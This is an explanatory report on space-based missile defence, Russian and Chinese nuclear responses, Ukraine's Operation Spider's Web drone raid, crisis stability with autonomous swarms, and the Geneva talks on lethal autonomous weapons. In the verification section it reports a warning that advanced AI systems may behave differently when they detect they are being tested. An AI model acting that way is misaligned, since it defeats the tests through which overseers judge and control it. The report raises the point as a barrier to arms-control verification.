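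Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, calculate the ratio by dividing the area that the satellites pass over by the area that one of them can reach. An interceptor's reach is its speed multiplied by the time left after the defender detects the launch and gives the order to fire. Suppose the interceptor flies at 4 kilometres a second and the defender needs 30 seconds to react. If the satellites' orbits take them as far north as the top of North Korea and equally far south of the equator, they pass over about 347 million square kilometres.

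| Missile | Engines burn for | Interceptor's reach | Absentee ratio | Satellites needed for four missiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's Hwasong-15 | 289 seconds | 1,036 km | 103 | 410 |
| Solid-fuel missile like China's DF-31 | about 190 seconds | 640 km | 270 | 1,080 |
| Notional fast-burning missile | 100 seconds | 280 km | 1,410 | 5,640 |

The bottom row agrees with Stein and colleagues' result of more than 5,000 interceptors for a handful of North Korean missiles. North Korea may not be able to build such a missile yet, so their figure describes a possible future threat. The calculation favours the defender because it assumes that interceptors reach full speed at once and never miss. Firing two at each missile would double every number in the last column.

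The attacker can largely determine how many satellites the defender needs by building missiles that burn faster. Cutting the time an interceptor has to reach the missile from 259 seconds to 70 multiplies the number of satellites by nearly 14, because the area within reach shrinks with the square of the time. Richard Garwin, an American physicist, estimated in 1990 that a missile with a 100-second burn would need to be only 5 per cent heavier. The defender could react faster, but a 15-second delay would leave no time for a person to decide, and the system might attack a peaceful space launch. Faster interceptors reach further but need much bigger rockets, and in Stein and colleagues' model the fastest ones make the smallest but most expensive constellation.

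General Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, has defended the interceptors as an answer to rivals who had "already put interceptors in space". When TWZ asked what he meant, a spokesperson named missiles that attack satellites from the ground or from aircraft, and a Chinese satellite with a grappling arm. None of these can stop a ballistic missile, so his explanation is weak. The growth of Chinese and North Korean missile forces is a better one. Cheaper launches also made the plan more practical. SpaceX already has about 10,500 Starlink satellites in orbit, so a constellation of thousands no longer looks impossible.

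### Russia's new weapons and the 2002 withdrawal

The United States left the ABM Treaty in June 2002 and built a small defence against long-range missiles, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California by 2017. The system is meant to stop a limited attack by a country like North Korea, as the National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American think tank, notes.

In March 2018 Vladimir Putin presented a set of new weapons as a way to restore Russia's deterrent after the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. *What happened to Putin's six nuclear super weapons?* (Cole, 2026) reviews their progress. Several are suited to getting past missile defences. Avangard is a glider that is released from an ICBM and can manoeuvre on its way down. Burevestnik is a cruise missile with a small nuclear reactor, which should let it fly low for thousands of kilometres and go around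 radars. Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo, so missile defences cannot intercept it. Sarmat, a heavy ICBM, has the range to attack the United States over the South Pole, where there are few American radars.

But the American defence that Russia faced was tiny. The 2010 New START treaty limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. If all 44 American interceptors had hit, they would have stopped less than 3 per cent of that number. Russia's fear makes more sense if its planners imagined a much larger defence, or an American first strike that left them few missiles to retaliate with. American planners had reasoned the same way about the Tallinn system in the 1960s.

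Russia also had other reasons to build these weapons. Soviet engineers began work on a gliding warhead in the 1980s, when the threat was Reagan's missile defence programme. Sarmat replaces the ageing SS-18, which Russia would have needed to retire in any case. Putin gave his speech less than three weeks before a presidential election. An American defence against ICBMs cannot explain two of the weapons that Cole lists, Kinzhal and Zircon, which have shorter ranges and which Russia has fired at Ukraine with conventional warheads.

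The withdrawal is therefore a plausible cause for Burevestnik and Poseidon, which offer little advantage over ordinary missiles unless the enemy has strong defences, but it is a poor explanation for the other weapons. The programme has been slow. Burevestnik had only two partial successes in at least 13 tests before a long flight in October 2025. An explosion during a 2019 test killed five people. Sarmat failed four of its five early tests, though satellite pictures from November 2026 suggest that it may be entering service, 24 years after the withdrawal.

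### China's build-up

China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The Pentagon put China's total in the low 200s in 2020. In 2021 researchers found three new fields of missile silos in northern China. Stein and colleagues count 320 silos across the three fields.

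A small American defence matters more to China than to Russia because China has fewer warheads. Suppose an American first strike destroyed 90 per cent of China's warheads, and 44 interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of hitting, were fired at the rest. From an arsenal of 200, 20 warheads would survive the strike and about two would get through. From 600, 60 would survive and about 29 would get through. With three times the arsenal, roughly 15 times as many warheads would get through.

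But the silos would be useful to China even if the United States had no interceptors. To destroy them, American planners would have to aim two warheads at each, or 640 in all, over 40 per cent of what New START allowed. Vipin Narang, a former Pentagon official, thinks China built them to upset American planning in this way. A larger arsenal might also discourage the United States from fighting over Taiwan.

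American missile defence was probably one of several reasons for China's nuclear build-up, but the timing suggests it was not the main one. The American interceptor force had stopped growing by the time China's new missile silos appeared. China had also passed 600 warheads before Trump announced Golden Dome, so that programme can affect only what China does next.

### Moscow and Beijing since 2025

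Russia and China called Golden Dome deeply destabilising in a joint statement in May 2025. Both had long had ideas about how to respond to such a system. In 1986 the Soviet physicist Yevgeni Velikhov and two colleagues described an "asymmetric response" to Reagan's missile defence programme. The Soviet Union would attack the defence's satellites and radars and would enlarge, modify and diversify its own missile force, rather than build a similar defence. According to Stein and colleagues, Chinese diplomats and officers later said that China would do the same.

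Parts of that response exist already. Russia has deployed Peresvet, a mobile laser that dazzles spy satellites, with at least five missile divisions. In 2017 it tested a missile whose warheads each have their own small rocket stage, and some analysts think China's DF-61, which first appeared at a parade in September 2025, works the same way. Once such a missile's engines stop, an interceptor can destroy only one of its warheads. All of these weapons programs began before Golden Dome, so they show that the two countries are able to respond but don't establish that they are doing so. North Korea said in February 2026, after Golden Dome began, that it would develop anti-satellite weapons, but it listed them among several military goals.

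Recent Russian nuclear threats have mostly concerned Ukraine and NATO. In November 2026 former president Dmitry Medvedev wrote that massive non-nuclear attacks could justify a preventive nuclear strike. Later that month a deputy defence minister said that building facilities for nuclear forces was a priority (Lemon, 2026, *Russia Prioritizing Nuclear Weapons Infrastructure as NATO Tensions Spike*). German intelligence reported that Russia could put a nuclear weapon in space within two months, which the Kremlin denied. Exploding one there could disable thousands of satellites, including orbiting interceptors. American officials were already discussing the Russian programme in 2024, so Golden Dome did not prompt it.

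New START expired in February 2026. Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, but Trump wanted "a better agreement" that included China, according to Averre's *Trump’s Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem* (2026). For the first time since 1972, no treaty limits the strategic weapons or missile defences of the United States and Russia. China has less reason to accept limits while its arsenal is much smaller than theirs. When Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

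The end of New START makes an American defence easier to offset. CBO's two wide-area surface layers have 372 interceptors. If each destroyed one warhead, Russia could make up the loss by moving 372 warheads from storage to missiles that have room for them. This would have broken the treaty's limit but is now legal, and it is much quicker than building new missiles.

### Would a limited defence prevent small attacks?

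Supporters of a limited defence mostly accept that it could not stop a full Russian attack, but they worry about smaller ones. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, says America's rivals are relying more on threats of limited nuclear use. A government might fire one or two missiles to frighten the United States into giving way, and an American president with no defence could only accept the damage or retaliate. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* argues that a shield gives leaders time and options. Tom Karako, a missile-defence specialist at CSIS, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that precise long-range conventional missiles could now do strategic damage without necessarily provoking a nuclear reply, and that nuclear deterrence may not prevent such attacks.

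The argument works best against an attacker with few warheads. With two interceptors fired at each warhead, as in the earlier examples, a single warhead has a 9 per cent chance of getting through. An attacker who wanted a 90 per cent chance of landing at least one would have to send 25. That might be most of North Korea's arsenal, and the attack would no longer look small. Russia could send that many on three missiles carrying ten warheads each.

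Even a "limited" attack could involve more than the ten missiles that CBO's space layer can engage at once. Lamb and Grego (2026) write in *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible* that a coercive strike by Russia or China might involve a dozen missiles carrying 60 warheads, and that an unauthorised launch from one Russian submarine might involve 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads. In either case, the missiles that the space layer could not engage would reach the surface layers, along with their decoys.

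Critics expect rivals to respond by building more. CBO says regional powers might buy more missiles or better countermeasures, and Russia and China might expand their forces even though they could already overwhelm the system. It also suggests that by deterring small raids, the shield could encourage large ones, since only a large attack would get through. That last effect seems less likely, because the United States would still retaliate against a large attack.

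Whether Russia and China respond depends on how large they expect the defence to become. Guetlein's first stage is limited, but Trump ordered a defence against every adversary, and the second stage has no published limit on its size. Russian and Chinese planners have to prepare now for 2035, and the Pentagon's secrecy gives them a reason to plan for the largest defence they think possible. The United States has not promised to keep the defence limited, which weakens the case for a limited one.

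### The 1985 cost test

CBO's space layer fails Nitze's cost test by a wide margin. If an attacker launched an eleventh ICBM with the first ten, the United States would need two more interceptors within reach, which means 780 more in orbit. They would cost about $17 billion and have to be replaced every five years. If the missile and its silo cost $100 million, an illustrative figure, the United States would spend about 170 times as much as the attacker. To pass the test, each satellite would have to cost less than about $128,000. At CBO's launch price of $500 a kilogram, which is lower than today's, launching 260 kilograms would use up that amount and leave nothing for the satellite itself. Russia and China already have far more than ten missiles, so they would not need to build an eleventh.

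In 1990 the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller calculated that Brilliant Pebbles would pass the test. They assumed that interceptors would have about 600 seconds to attack a Soviet SS-18, but its engines burn for only about 245 seconds, and it would have released nearly all its warheads by 600 seconds. With 30 seconds allowed for reaction, intercepting the missile before its engines stop would take seven times as many satellites.

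Stein and colleagues find one cheaper case, a constellation against Russia's Sarmat missiles. They estimate it would cost about $4 billion to set up, but only if each interceptor cost $1.3 million, a seventeenth of CBO's figure. Most of the warheads would also escape before the interceptor arrived.

Ground-based interceptors compare better on cost than space-based ones, most of which are out of range at any given time. The part of the current interceptor that strikes the warhead costs about $60 million at today's prices, so firing two costs at least $120 million. Against a $100 million missile with one warhead, the ratio of defender's to attacker's cost is 1.2, close to even. Adding decoys or more warheads quickly shifts the ratio in the attacker's favour. Lamb and Grego report that physicists do not expect even an improved version of the current system to reliably stop more than a small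 number of missiles with simple countermeasures in the next 15 years.

Nitze's other condition, survivability, is also hard to meet in orbit. A 1990 study at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the weapons laboratory where Brilliant Pebbles originated, estimated that small missiles fired at undefended interceptor satellites would have a cost advantage of about 40 to 1. The anti-satellite missiles that Russia and China have tested are probably much more expensive than the small ones in the study. But the absentee ratio also helps the attacker, because opening a path for ten missiles requires disabling only the 20 or so interceptors within reach, while the United States has to pay for all 7,800. The attacker's main risk is that shooting at the satellites would warn Washington that missiles were about to follow.

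## Operation Spider's Web, crisis stability and proposals for limits

Bombers parked in the open tempt an enemy to strike first, much as interceptors in orbit would. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine destroyed several of Russia's long-range bombers with small quadcopters it had smuggled into the country.

### The attack

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) spent about 18 months preparing Operation Spider's Web. Its agents hid drones under the roofs of wooden cabins, which trucks carried to within a few kilometres of Russian air bases. The roofs then opened by remote control and the drones flew out. Ukraine named four target bases: Belaya in Siberia (about 4,300 kilometres from Ukraine), Olenya in the Arctic, and Dyagilevo and Ivanovo in western Russia. Another truck burned near a fifth base, Ukrainka in the Russian Far East, before its drones could attack.

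President Zelenskyy said that Ukraine used 117 drones, each with its own pilot. The pilots controlled them over Russia's mobile-phone network, and autopilot software held the drones steady to help pilots cope with the delay in video and commands. According to the SBU, a drone that lost its connection continued along a planned route with the help of artificial intelligence and detonated automatically at the target. The SBU has not said how many drones finished their flight this way. None is known to have coordinated with the others, so this was a mass attack, not a swarm.

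The counts of aircraft differ widely.

| Source | Aircraft hit | Aircraft destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SBU | 41 | not given separately |
| American officials, speaking to Reuters | up to 20 | about 10 |
| Christian Freuding, a German general | more than 12 | not given |
| Russian deputy foreign minister | some damaged | none |

The estimates differ partly because the sources counted different things. A quadcopter can hit a bomber without destroying it, and satellite pictures show a burnt-out aircraft but may miss a hole in a wing. Some of the aircraft in Ukraine's videos also seem to have been out of service already. The SBU said it had hit 34 per cent of Russia's cruise-missile carriers, which implies a fleet of about 120. Ten destroyed aircraft would be 8 per cent of that fleet, and Freuding put the damage at about a tenth. The American figures are the best guide, since the United States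 has good satellites and had less reason than Russia or Ukraine to distort the result.

Even ten bombers were a heavy loss, because Russia stopped building the Tu-95 and the Tu-22M3, the types hit hardest, in the early 1990s. Ukraine used about 12 drones for each aircraft destroyed.

### What air forces changed

Russia responded first by moving its bombers. Satellite pictures from the following days showed that aircraft had left Belaya and Olenya for other bases, some in the Far East. Russia had already begun to build shelters for fighter jets at bases near Ukraine, but a Tu-95, with its 50-metre wingspan, needs a far bigger one. Regional authorities also cut mobile internet much more often. Na Svyazi, a Russian monitoring project, counted 69 shutdowns in May 2025 and more than 2,000 in July. The shutdowns were aimed at drones in general, but they would also have broken the link that the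 Spider's Web pilots relied on.

New START allowed shelters that protect weapons from the weather, and Russia had suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Some commentators still blamed arms control for the bombers being parked in the open, because the treaty let each side count the other's forces by satellite.

The American reaction was mostly administrative. Two days after the attack General David Allvin, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, said it showed that places that seemed impenetrable might not be. On 6 June President Trump ordered federal agencies to form a task force on drones in American airspace, and in August the Pentagon created its own counter-drone task force. The Air Force had already been warned in December 2023, when unidentified drones flew over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia on 17 nights. It still parks B-52 bombers outdoors at their bases in Louisiana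 and North Dakota.

China had begun hardening its air bases much earlier, to protect them from missiles. *Concrete Sky*, a Hudson Institute report by Timothy Walton and Thomas Shugart (2025), found that China had more than doubled its hardened aircraft shelters since the early 2010s, to over 800. In the same period the United States had added two within 1,000 nautical miles of the Taiwan Strait, excluding its bases in South Korea. Operation Spider's Web strengthened the existing case for shelters by showing that drones, which cost much less than missiles, also threaten parked aircraft.

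### Do cheap drones reward striking first?

Crisis stability fails when a first strike can remove most of the enemy's means of reply. Spider's Web fell far short of that. On the night of 5 June Russia fired more than 400 drones and about 45 missiles at Ukraine and called the raid a response. Most of the missiles were Kh-101s, which bombers launch. Spider's Web also took place more than three years into a war, so it cannot show whether the same weapons would have tempted a government at peace to strike first.

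Israel's attack on Iran 12 days later was a better test. On 13 June 2025 Israel opened the war with more than 200 aircraft, and its agents used drones hidden inside Iran against missile launchers and air defences. The drones were a small part of the attack, but it was a real first strike, and it worked well enough for Israeli aircraft to fly over Iran with little opposition. Iran still fired more than 500 ballistic missiles over the following 12 days. Striking first reduced Israel's losses in the war but did not remove Iran's ability to retaliate.

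Drones hidden on a rival's territory also give a government a reason to use them early in a crisis, before someone finds them. If Russian police had searched one of the trucks, they would probably have looked for others, and 18 months of work would have been lost. A government that suspects such weapons are on its territory has a reason to act quickly too. Drones stored at home in scattered warehouses would not put this pressure on either government.

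Cheap defences weaken the case for striking first. Suppose 30 drones reach a base with 20 bombers. If the bombers stand in the open, the drones can hit all 20. If the air force spreads them among 60 identical light hangars and each drone can wreck one hangar, the drones will hit about 10 bombers. Moving half of the bombers to another base would force the attacker to smuggle in a second truck. But each new base needs guards, jammers and guns, and the planners in the Taiwan exercise found widely spaced bases much harder to protect than a single island.

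Small charges also limit what a first strike can achieve. A few kilograms of explosive can burn a bomber with fuel in its wings, but cannot break a missile silo built to survive a nearby nuclear explosion. Quadcopters also cannot reach a submarine at sea. Russia keeps most of its deployed nuclear warheads in silos, on submarines and on mobile launchers. The mobile launchers are easier to damage than silos, but harder to target because they move.

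The most worrying targets are early-warning radars, which detect incoming nuclear missiles. In May 2024 a Ukrainian drone damaged one at Armavir in southern Russia. A country that loses such a radar in a crisis has less time to judge whether an alarm is real, even if the attacker only wanted to keep its own drones from being detected.

Russia did not respond to Spider's Web with nuclear weapons, although its November 2024 doctrine lists attacks that would disrupt a nuclear response among the possible grounds for using them. This is good evidence that damage to nuclear bombers does not automatically lead to nuclear war. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not have followed the raid with a disarming strike. If American or Chinese drones had damaged the same bombers, Russian leaders would have had to consider whether a missile attack would follow.

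### Speed, accidents and flash wars

So far people have chosen the moment of attack. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, were concerned with what happens when they no longer do. Their article *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017) builds its argument in steps:

1. Weapons that choose targets by themselves react faster than weapons that wait for a person, so once one military has them its rivals will want them too. The technology is largely civilian and software is easy to copy, so they will spread.
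2. In a severe crisis, two hostile swarms may operate close to each other. The side that shoots second could lose most of its drones, so each has a reason to let its software fire without asking.
3. Nobody can test the two swarms together beforehand, because no military would lend its control software to the enemy. Their behaviour when they meet is therefore unpredictable.
4. A false signal, such as sunlight that looks like a rocket flame, could start an exchange before anyone has checked it.

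Altmann and Sauer add that swarms could help find and attack nuclear forces, which would extend the danger from conventional crises to nuclear ones. They conclude that human control is worth keeping partly because it is slow.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later oversaw the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, is more cautious about the size of the risk. *When Speed Kills* (2019) separates two features of these weapons, faster operations and less human control. Speed matters for deterrence because a government that fears a quick defeat may attack early or hand more decisions to machines. The problem gets worse if it cannot tell how good its rival's weapons are, which is hard to judge because their quality depends mostly on software that photographs don't show. But Horowitz thinks commanders have strong reasons to avoid weapons they cannot control, since an unreliable weapon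 endangers their own troops and plans.

Because software is hard to inspect, automated retaliation is also hard to use as a deterrent. In theory, a machine that will certainly retaliate deters better than a leader who may lose their nerve. If American ships had been programmed to fire on any vessel that crossed the blockade of Cuba in 1962, the threat would have been very credible, provided that Moscow believed no one could switch the program off, but President Kennedy could not have proved that.

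Scharre's idea of a "flash war", developed in *Army of None* (2018), draws on the US stock market crash of 6 May 2010. The Dow Jones index fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within the hour, as automatic trading programs reacted to one another. Regulators then extended the rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. Scharre reasons that rival militaries will also run programs hidden from one another, that these will act faster than people can intervene, and that no outside authority will be able to halt them.

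In a harmless case of automated escalation in 2011, two Amazon booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of a biology textbook to $23.7 million before anyone noticed. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at 1.2706 times the first's, so each round multiplied the price by about 1.27. At that rate a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds. Each program did what its owner intended, and the growth came from their interaction, as in Jervis's example of an arms race that never levels off.

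The flash-war argument is strongest where armed drones already patrol next to each other, as they might over a disputed strait. It is weak for swarms that start from home, because drones, unlike share prices, have to travel. Two swarms five kilometres apart that fly at each other at 100 kilometres an hour each meet after 90 seconds, which is long enough for an officer to recall one of them but too short for two governments to talk. If they start 500 metres apart, they meet after nine seconds.

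Defensive weapons are also the most likely to fire by themselves. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries that relied heavily on automation shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Because the aircraft were allied, the shootdowns led to an inquiry, but the same mistake against a Chinese or Russian aircraft in a crisis could start a war. This has not happened so far, though no two rivals have yet deployed large autonomous swarms near each other.

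### Telling defence from attack

At short range, interceptor drones fail Jervis's condition that states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. The quadcopters used in Spider's Web and Ukraine's interceptors are both small electric aircraft with explosive charges. An interceptor stored beside a power station in Kyiv can only protect it, but the same aircraft in a truck outside Belaya could damage a bomber. Its use depends on its location and software, and a rival can't see either by satellite.

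Other states can more easily recognise fixed defences as defensive. Concrete hangars cannot be smuggled into another country to launch an attack, and a gun with a range of three kilometres threatens only what comes within that range. A state that wanted to reassure its neighbours could favour nets, shelters, guns and microwave weapons over large stocks of interceptor drones, though it would protect a smaller area.

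Whether a strong defence encourages a first strike depends on who has it. In the earlier example, two states have 100 attack drones each, and each drone that gets through destroys one enemy drone on the ground. The table shows what happens if both have equally good defences and one launches all its drones first.

| Drones that each defence can stop | Drones lost by the state struck first | Drones left for the reply | Replies that get through |
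|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The state that fires first loses nothing in any row, so the second column shows how many drones it saves by not waiting. That number falls from 100 to zero as both sides' defences improve. Strong, equal defences therefore reduce the incentive to strike first in a crisis.

Unequal defences can leave one side unable to deter the other. Suppose states A and B have 100 drones each, every drone that gets through destroys one enemy drone, and A can stop 90 drones while B can stop only 20. If A strikes first, it destroys 80 of B's drones and stops the 20 that remain. If B strikes first, only 10 of its drones get through, while 70 of the 90 drones in A's reply do. A has little to fear from waiting, so it has no urgent reason to strike first, but it can attack whenever it likes and suffer almost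 no damage. B's sensible response is to build more drones or to attack before A's defence is finished. The second is more dangerous, and it is a reason to worry about any shield that takes ten years to build.

The example leaves out attacks on the defence itself. Interceptor drones, radars and their crews are also on the ground, and an attacker that destroys them first gains more than they cost. On 7 October 2023, Hamas fighters stopped Iron Dome crews from reloading by attacking them on the ground.

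### The talks in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so any of the 128 member states can block one. In 2023 the member states gave the Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (GGE on LAWS) three years to write the elements of an agreement, without settling whether it would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, worked from a draft that he revised after each round of talks.

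The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) describes an autonomous weapon as one or more weapons and other components that together "can identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. It would ban the use of weapons that cannot comply with the laws of war or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal under restrictions. Commanders should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. A learning system should not be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, and troops should be able to switch a weapon off in time.

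In September 2025, 42 countries called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations (Automated Decision Research, *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). The number passed 70 during the March 2026 session (Varella, *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, 2026). At that session, the United States resisted the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, which many delegations thought too weak.

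By early September the group had a report, including a description of the weapons, that all 128 states could accept (AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)). Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted the convention's review conference in November to grant a mandate to negotiate a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states in favour of binding rules or open to them. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented the mandate. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough.

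The conference instead told the experts to write an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off the choice between a binding protocol and a voluntary framework until they finish. The Swiss president of the conference called this a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which looks after the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear mandate for a treaty. The decision commits the states to an instrument, whereas the previous mandate asked only for its elements. But it cannot produce a binding rule before late 2028, and any member can still block one then. By comparison, Russia increased its monthly launches of jet-powered drones more than tenfold between June and October 2026.

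Bangladesh's delegate told the September session that arms control "is rarely an act of goodwill" and that states limit weapons when this makes them safer, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. By that standard, a limit on swarms is unlikely for now, because Ukraine's armed forces lack pilots and need cheap automation, and China and the United States are both spending heavily on coordinated drones.

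### How the drafts treat anti-drone weapons

The dispute over the word "lethal" was partly about whether the definition should cover defensive swarms, which shoot at machines. According to the United Nations (2026) transcript of the session's opening debate, the United States and India asked for a definition limited to weapons that use "lethal force". Russia wanted to add that the weapons cause the death of a person, because otherwise the text would cover attacks that damage only objects. China wanted to describe them as designed to kill people. An interceptor that could hit only drones would fall outside the Russian or Chinese definition.

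Panama objected that the laws of war protect civilian objects as well as civilians. Switzerland preferred the existing compromise because adding wording on this would create new boundaries to interpret. The December 2025 draft already included weapons used only "to damage or destroy objects", and the chair kept the point. Before the group adopted its report, he recorded its understanding of the description: "What matters is what a system is capable of doing." According to a United Nations transcript, a weapon's purpose and main function do not count, and the group had considered wording based on them but not adopted it. A government therefore cannot exclude a swarm from the description by calling it defensive.

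The remaining exception applies when the people planning or carrying out the attack choose the specific target or specific group of targets. The chair's example of such a group was a particular formation that those people have identified. A whole category of targets from which the machine picks does not qualify. This reading gives roughly the following results for the weapons of recent wars.

| Weapon | Covered by the description? |
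|---|---|
| Interceptor drone that a pilot steers to a Shahed | No |
| Interceptor that locks on to a Shahed its pilot has chosen | No |
| Defensive swarm launched at one raid that the crew has identified | Probably not |
| Defensive swarm that patrols and attacks any drone it meets | Yes |
| Attack swarm that looks for any armoured vehicle in an area | Yes |

Pakistan and the ICRC had feared that "group of targets" would allow a weapon programmed to hunt tanks in general, and the chair's explanation largely addresses that concern. Brazil raised a harder case, a drone that receives a specific target and then circles for hours or days, during which civilians may move close to the target. Brazil wanted the exception to apply only if a person also chose the time and circumstances of the attack. Defensive drones would meet that stricter condition more easily, because an interceptor's flight lasts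 minutes.

The December draft covers defensive swarms but does not ban them. A swarm that guards a base, flies inside a fixed perimeter and attacks only drones would meet most of the draft's restrictions, except the limit on the number of engagements. A defence built to stop 50 drones in half a minute has to be able to fire dozens of times without asking for approval, so a limit low enough to restrain an attack swarm would be too low for the defence to work. Negotiators could solve this by setting a higher limit for weapons that can hit only things in the air, if they could agree on how to check that.

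The ICRC's proposal would leave anti-drone weapons largely alone. ICRC (2026) proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as attack drones, but not trucks or bridges that become targets only because of their use. This would restrain the drones in Choussat's scenario, which hunt people in a city, while still allowing the machines that could stop them. It would also allow swarms to attack bombers and radars, so it would do little for crisis stability.

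States did not settle which existing systems to exclude entirely from the instrument, so the status of ship-defence guns and similar weapons remains open. Italy suggested postponing the question until the instrument is negotiated. The American directive on autonomy already exempts some supervised defences from senior review.

### Could anyone check a limit on swarms?

The December draft has no clause on verification between states. It calls for each government to review its own weapons, train its own troops and investigate its own incidents, and encourages governments to share their methods voluntarily.

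Verification of earlier treaties relied on things that are big and slow to build, such as the radars that satellites could watch under the ABM Treaty. The 117 drones used in Spider's Web fitted into a few trucks, and Ukraine's forces were receiving that many interceptor drones about every three hours in December 2025. A limit on the number of small quadcopters would be impossible to verify. A limit might be feasible for larger weapons such as the Geran-5, which need jet engines from a few suppliers, though inspectors would still have to distinguish them from ordinary cruise missiles.

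A limit on autonomy is harder still to verify, because a software update can add autonomy to drones that an inspector has already approved. Governments are also unlikely to show their code. Turkey said in September that the experts' report should not require anyone to share source code or training data. Even full access might not be enough to verify a limit. INHR, an organisation that runs talks between experts from leading military powers, warned the same session that advanced systems may behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

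In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Altmann proposed getting round this by checking attacks instead of weapons. For each attack, the military would store the video, the operator's commands and the time. A computer would turn this record into a short code, called a hash, and any change to the record would produce a different code. The state would deposit the code with an international body but could keep the record secret. If another state later alleged that a machine had attacked by itself, the accused state could show inspectors the record, and they could check it against the code.

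The method could show that a person had ordered a particular attack, but not that the weapon lacked an automatic mode. A government at war could refuse to open its records. The method also needs a link to carry the operator's commands, and jamming cuts that link. Ukraine and Russia have both been moving towards drones that need no link in the last part of their flight.

Horowitz and Scharre suggested more modest steps in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a CNAS report. One is an agreement on autonomous vehicles modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres around each other's ships. States could also mark autonomous drones, keep them out of certain areas, or program them not to fire first. Rivals can observe most of this behaviour by radar and camera, without seeing any software. Such rules would help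 prevent the flash wars that Scharre describes, where patrolling swarms meet by accident, but they would not stop a planned attack from hidden trucks. Shelters and dispersal protect better against that kind of attack.
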